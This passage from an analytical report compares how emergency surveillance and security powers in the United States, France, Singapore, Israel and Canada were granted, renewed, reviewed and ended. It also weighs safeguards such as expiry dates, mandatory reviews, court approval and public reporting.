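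Congress set an expiry date each time it renewed section 702. The 2024 renewal lasted two years, the shortest term until then, according to *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. In April 2026 Congress extended the law twice, first by ten days and then by about six weeks. The House passed the second extension by 261 votes to 111 (The Washington Times, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, with 19 conservatives joining 199 Democrats in voting against it (McKinnon, 2026, *Spy Power Extension Fails as Conservatives Demand Privacy Reforms*). Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008 (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*).

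The surveillance did not stop, because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. The court reportedly approved a one-year order in March, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Supporters hope to restore section 702 before then through the annual defence bill, which may also carry the new limits on military AI. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the law, wants it restored before the new Congress arrives because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

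Section 702 has a stronger claim to usefulness than the phone records did. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), from the Senate Republican Leader's office, quotes a warning by the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing it would "increase risk to the Joint Force". The 60% figure shows heavy use, but not how much agencies could learn in other ways or whether they need to search for Americans' messages without a warrant.

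### France after the Paris attacks

French police normally need approval from a prosecutor or judge to search a home in a criminal inquiry, unless they catch someone in the act. On the night of 13 November 2015, as attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris, the government declared a state of emergency under a law from 1955. Prefects, who represent the government locally, could then order searches at any hour without a judge's approval. The interior minister could place people under house arrest for up to 12 hours a day.

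People could challenge these measures in the administrative courts, but usually only after police had acted. Officials soon used the powers for purposes other than fighting terrorism. Before the United Nations climate summit in Paris that December, they put about two dozen activists under house arrest. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, allowed this because the terrorist threat had left police too stretched to deal with violent protests as well.

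The searches were most useful at the start. In January 2016 Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the National Assembly's monitoring of the emergency, said most of the benefit had already passed because police had lost the advantage of surprise. By the end of that year police had searched more than 4,000 places, found several hundred weapons and opened about 20 investigations into terrorist conspiracy. These figures do not measure how many plots the searches disrupted, but they suggest that the great majority of searches did not uncover one.

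Parliament extended the emergency six times. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency by another six months.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but a new law added milder versions of its main powers to ordinary counterterrorism law. Police again needed a judge's approval for searches. Monitoring orders replaced house arrest. The interior minister could confine people to their municipality and make them report to police daily, but could not keep them at home. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them to July 2021, and a 2021 law then made them permanent. That law also made permanent a trial begun in 2015, in which intelligence services run algorithms over communications data to look for signs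 of terrorism.

The 2024 Olympics, rather than an attack, prompted France's other trial of automated surveillance. A law of May 2023 let police and transport operators use AI, but not facial recognition, to look for eight kinds of event in camera footage, including fires, abandoned objects and crowd surges. They previously had no specific legal basis for this kind of analysis. The law covered large sports and cultural events generally and ran until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games closed.

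A committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of the Council of State, evaluated the trial. Its January 2025 report found that the software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas and vehicles going the wrong way, but poor at detecting fires and people who had fallen. On the national railway's cameras, the software raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful to staff.

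Parliament nevertheless passed a transport security bill that would have extended the trial to March 2027. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little connection with the rest of the bill. The Council did not rule on whether the software worked or threatened privacy. The trial had lapsed by then, but the government put a new end date of 31 December 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which the Senate passed in June 2025.

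### Pandemic tracking in Singapore and Israel

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which other phones had been nearby, and the record stayed on the phone unless its owner tested positive. The main safeguard was ministers' promise that officials would use the record only for contact tracing. But Singapore's general data protection law does not bind public agencies, and police can demand data for a criminal investigation under the criminal procedure code.

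In January 2021, when almost 80% of residents had joined the programme, a minister confirmed in parliament that police could obtain the data. Police had already tried to use it in a murder case. There was no independent regulator to stop this, but many users complained publicly. Within a month, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime and made misuse punishable by up to two years in prison. The new law still allowed a use that the original promise had ruled out.

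The government said its digital tools cut the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. It shut TraceTogether down in February 2023 and deleted the data, except for the records in the murder case.

Since 2002 Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, had already been able to obtain communications data from phone companies for security purposes. In March 2020 the government issued emergency regulations that let Shin Bet also use this data to find people who had been near Covid-19 patients. A health ministry would normally have found these people by asking patients whom they had met.

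Civil liberties groups petitioned the Supreme Court, which ruled in April 2020 that tracking could not continue unless parliament passed a law authorizing it. Parliament approved a temporary law in July and later extended it. In March 2021 the court limited tracking to patients who refused to cooperate with human investigators or reported no contacts.

Human investigators were also more accurate. Israel's State Comptroller, the public auditor, found that about 3.5% of the people Shin Bet identified were infected, compared with 24% of those found by investigators. Shin Bet could trace people a patient could not name, such as strangers on a bus, so the two methods did not find quite the same contacts. But Shin Bet's tracing also sent many healthy people into quarantine.

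Tracking ended as infections fell. The government revived it for a few days in late 2021, when the Omicron variant arrived. Shin Bet kept the underlying database because it predated the pandemic.

### Canada's nine-day emergency

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced the War Measures Act, which the government had used in 1970 to arrest hundreds of people without charge. Under the 1988 Act, parliament must vote on a declaration soon after the government makes it. A public order emergency lapses after 30 days unless the government renews it and parliament agrees. An inquiry must start within 60 days of the end of any emergency and report within 360.

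Justin Trudeau's government used the Emergencies Act for the first time on 14 February 2022, against lorry drivers and other protesters who had occupied central Ottawa and blocked border crossings. The emergency orders banned certain gatherings, let officials require towing companies to help, and made banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Banks froze about 280 accounts. The House of Commons approved the declaration by 185 to 151, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February while the Senate was still debating it.

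Police cleared Ottawa within days, but whether they needed the extra powers is disputed. They had already reopened the most important border crossing, the Ambassador Bridge, under ordinary law the day before the declaration. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, reluctantly concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, but he thought reasonable people could disagree. The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the declaration was unreasonable and that some measures violated constitutional rights. An appeal court agreed in January 2026.

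The emergency powers ended, with one exception. The orders had required crowdfunding platforms and some payment companies to register with Canada's financial intelligence agency, and in April 2022 the government made similar duties permanent through ordinary regulations.

### The cases compared

| Power | Safeguard it lifted | Who could object | What it achieved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
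| US bulk phone records | Court order based on individual suspicion | A secret court that heard only the government | Minimal value, according to the oversight board | Bulk collection ended in 2015 and section 215 lapsed in 2020 |
| US interception, later section 702 | Court order for each target | At first nobody outside, later the secret court and Congress | Heavily used in intelligence reports | The statute lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues |
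| French emergency powers | Judge or prosecutor's approval for searches | Administrative courts, mostly afterwards | Weapons and about 20 terrorism investigations by the end of 2016 | Milder versions, permanent since 2021 |
| French video trial | Lack of legal authority for AI analysis | Constitutional Council | Mixed accuracy | Lapsed in March 2025, then the government sought to revive it |
| Singapore's TraceTogether | Promise to use data only for tracing | Parliament and public opinion | Faster tracing, according to the government | Shut down, with data from one case kept |
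| Israel's phone tracking | Limit of Shin Bet's data to security purposes | Supreme Court and parliament | Many contacts found, few of them infected | Tracking ended, database remains |
| Canada's emergency orders | Ordinary limits on asset freezes and protest bans | Parliament, then courts | Helped to clear blockades, but the need is disputed | Registration duties for payment firms |

The powers that lapsed without a close substitute were mostly for emergencies with a visible end. Canadians could see that the lorries had gone, and Singaporeans and Israelis could see from infection figures that the pandemic had eased. Terrorism has no such visible end, and the Nice attack shows how easily a new event can cancel a plan to end emergency powers.

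Their main users also had less reason to keep them. Health officials no longer needed TraceTogether once they stopped tracing contacts, and Shin Bet's leaders had been reluctant to track patients at all. But the American and French powers served agencies whose work would continue indefinitely. Section 215 is the exception because it ended despite belonging to a permanent agency. By 2020 the NSA had little use for the call records, and few legislators were willing to compromise to save them.

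Many of the people affected also knew they were affected. A Canadian whose bank card stopped working could complain at once, while an American whose call records were in an NSA database had no way of knowing there was anything to complain about. These explanations overlap, and seven powers are too few to tell which matters most.

### Expiry dates

Nearly all of these powers had an end date or needed regular renewal. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020, which suspended some duties of councils and let officials detain infectious people, had both a two-year expiry date and a parliamentary vote every six months.

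| Power | Who could renew it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US warrantless programme | The president | He renewed it every 30 to 45 days for years |
| US bulk phone records | The secret court | It renewed its order about every 90 days |
| US section 215 | Congress | It granted at least eight extensions, then let the section lapse |
| US section 702 | Congress | It renewed the section repeatedly until June 2026 |
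| French state of emergency | Parliament | It granted six extensions, then moved the main powers into ordinary law |
| French powers of 2017 | Parliament | It granted one extension, then removed the expiry date |
| French video trial | Parliament | It voted for an extension, which failed on procedure |
| British Coronavirus Act | House of Commons | It voted three times to keep the powers, and most expired after two years |
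| Canadian emergency | Government and parliament | The government ended it before the 30 days were up |

Bush's programme had the same weakness as the National Emergencies Act, because the president renewed his own powers. Requiring renewal every six weeks did not help, and signing the same authorisation that often for years probably made it feel like paperwork.

Legislatures also renewed most of the powers, but they sometimes required changes in return. CyberScoop reported that supporters of the 2024 renewal of section 702 count 56 changes in it, made after hundreds of thousands of improper searches came to light. An expiry date can also work against reform. A narrow warrant requirement failed in the Senate that year by 42 votes to 50, and EPIC's *FISA Section 702* attributes the defeat to pressure from the White House and fear that the power would soon expire. The same renewal extended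 the power to more kinds of company and to information on drug trafficking.

Routine renewal can even strengthen a doubtful power. Congress extended section 215 twice while the NSA was secretly using it to collect phone records, and the government later argued that Congress had thereby approved the collection. The oversight board rejected this because the programme contradicted the plain meaning of the law, and because accepting the argument would have kept the public from knowing what the law was.

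Section 702 also shows that surveillance may continue after the law authorizing it expires. Collection can continue for nine months after the lapse, which gives agencies time to adjust but also takes much of the pressure off Congress. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). If the president signed one, some surveillance could again rest on his authority alone, as it did in 2001.

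The British votes had a different weakness. Members of Parliament could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a package, so anyone who wanted to end the detention power also had to vote against measures such as emergency registration of nurses. Most lockdown rules were made under a public health act of 1984, which the six-monthly votes didn't cover. This limits the usefulness of an expiry date when a government can get the same result under another law.

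### Mandatory reviews

Canada's inquiry is the best example of a compulsory review. The government could not avoid it, the deadline was fixed, and the prime minister and other ministers testified in public. But the government refused to release the legal advice behind its decision, so Rouleau could not see an important part of the ministers' reasoning when he judged whether they had acted reasonably. The inquiry also could not overturn anything. It was useful because it gave Canadians a detailed account within a year, while the first court judgment took almost two.

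The American review of Bush's programme came too late for legislators to learn from it before they approved the programme's successor. Congress ordered the review in the same 2008 law that created that successor, section 702, and the inspectors general of five agencies reported a year later (Inspectors General, 2009). They found that the programme had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear, according to a press account reproduced in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) by Nancy Pelosi's office.

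The French video evaluation reported specific error rates before the vote, but Parliament still voted for an extension. The law did not link renewal to any level of accuracy, so even a much worse report would have had no automatic effect. Some of the software's functions did work, and supporters could argue that a trial with mixed results deserves more time.

A review probably has the most effect when somebody who can end the power is already looking for a reason to act. Legislators and the president asked for the oversight board's report on phone records after the Snowden leaks, though no expiry clause required it. Reformers then used its evidence in the debate leading to the 2015 law.

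### Outside approval

Judges on a secret American court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of phone records after hearing only from the government. Former judges of the court told the oversight board that they were comfortable hearing only the government's side on individual targets, but wanted to hear opposing views on new programmes. The court did not issue an opinion explaining its legal reasoning for the bulk collection until August 2013, seven years after first approving it.

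The court was stricter in 2007, when a judge insisted on approving each target of the former warrantless programme. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and within months Congress passed a temporary law that removed the requirement and led to section 702. Congress was entitled to do this, but it means that court approval protects people only as long as legislators support it.

Israel's Supreme Court had more effect because civil liberties groups could argue against the government and tracking was still under way. Its first ruling forced parliament to take responsibility for the tracking, and its second removed most patients from the programme. France's experience shows the value of requiring approval early. During the emergency, a court could rule a house search unlawful only after police had carried it out. Since 2017, police have needed a judge's approval before they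 search.

Canada's courts ruled much too late to protect anyone's bank account. Their judgments may still influence the next government that considers declaring an emergency, because its lawyers will know that judges can reject the justification.

### Public reporting

Publishing figures seems to have helped reduce the FBI's searches for Americans' data under section 702. By the FBI's own count, these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, a drop of 94%. Reporting was not the only cause, because the FBI had also tightened its internal rules and Congress put some of them into law in 2024. But the figures let critics see whether those changes worked, and also that searches had risen again since 2024, when there were 5,518.

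Britain's government had to report on the Coronavirus Act every two months, which made it easier to drop powers that nobody was using. Prosecutors reviewed charges brought under the Act and found that police had misused the Act's power over infectious people in every case. This weakened the argument for keeping that power.

A government can publish regular reports and still leave out the uses people would object to. Official reporting did not expose the most serious problems in the American programmes. Journalists revealed the warrantless surveillance, and Snowden leaked the phone records programme. In Singapore, a parliamentary question was enough to reveal that police could access contact-tracing data, but by then most residents had joined the programme.

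Secrecy continues to limit the debate over section 702. In April 2026 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to release the court's latest order within 15 days. The order was still unpublished in early December, so the public could not read the court's most recent assessment of the surveillance that Congress was being asked to renew.
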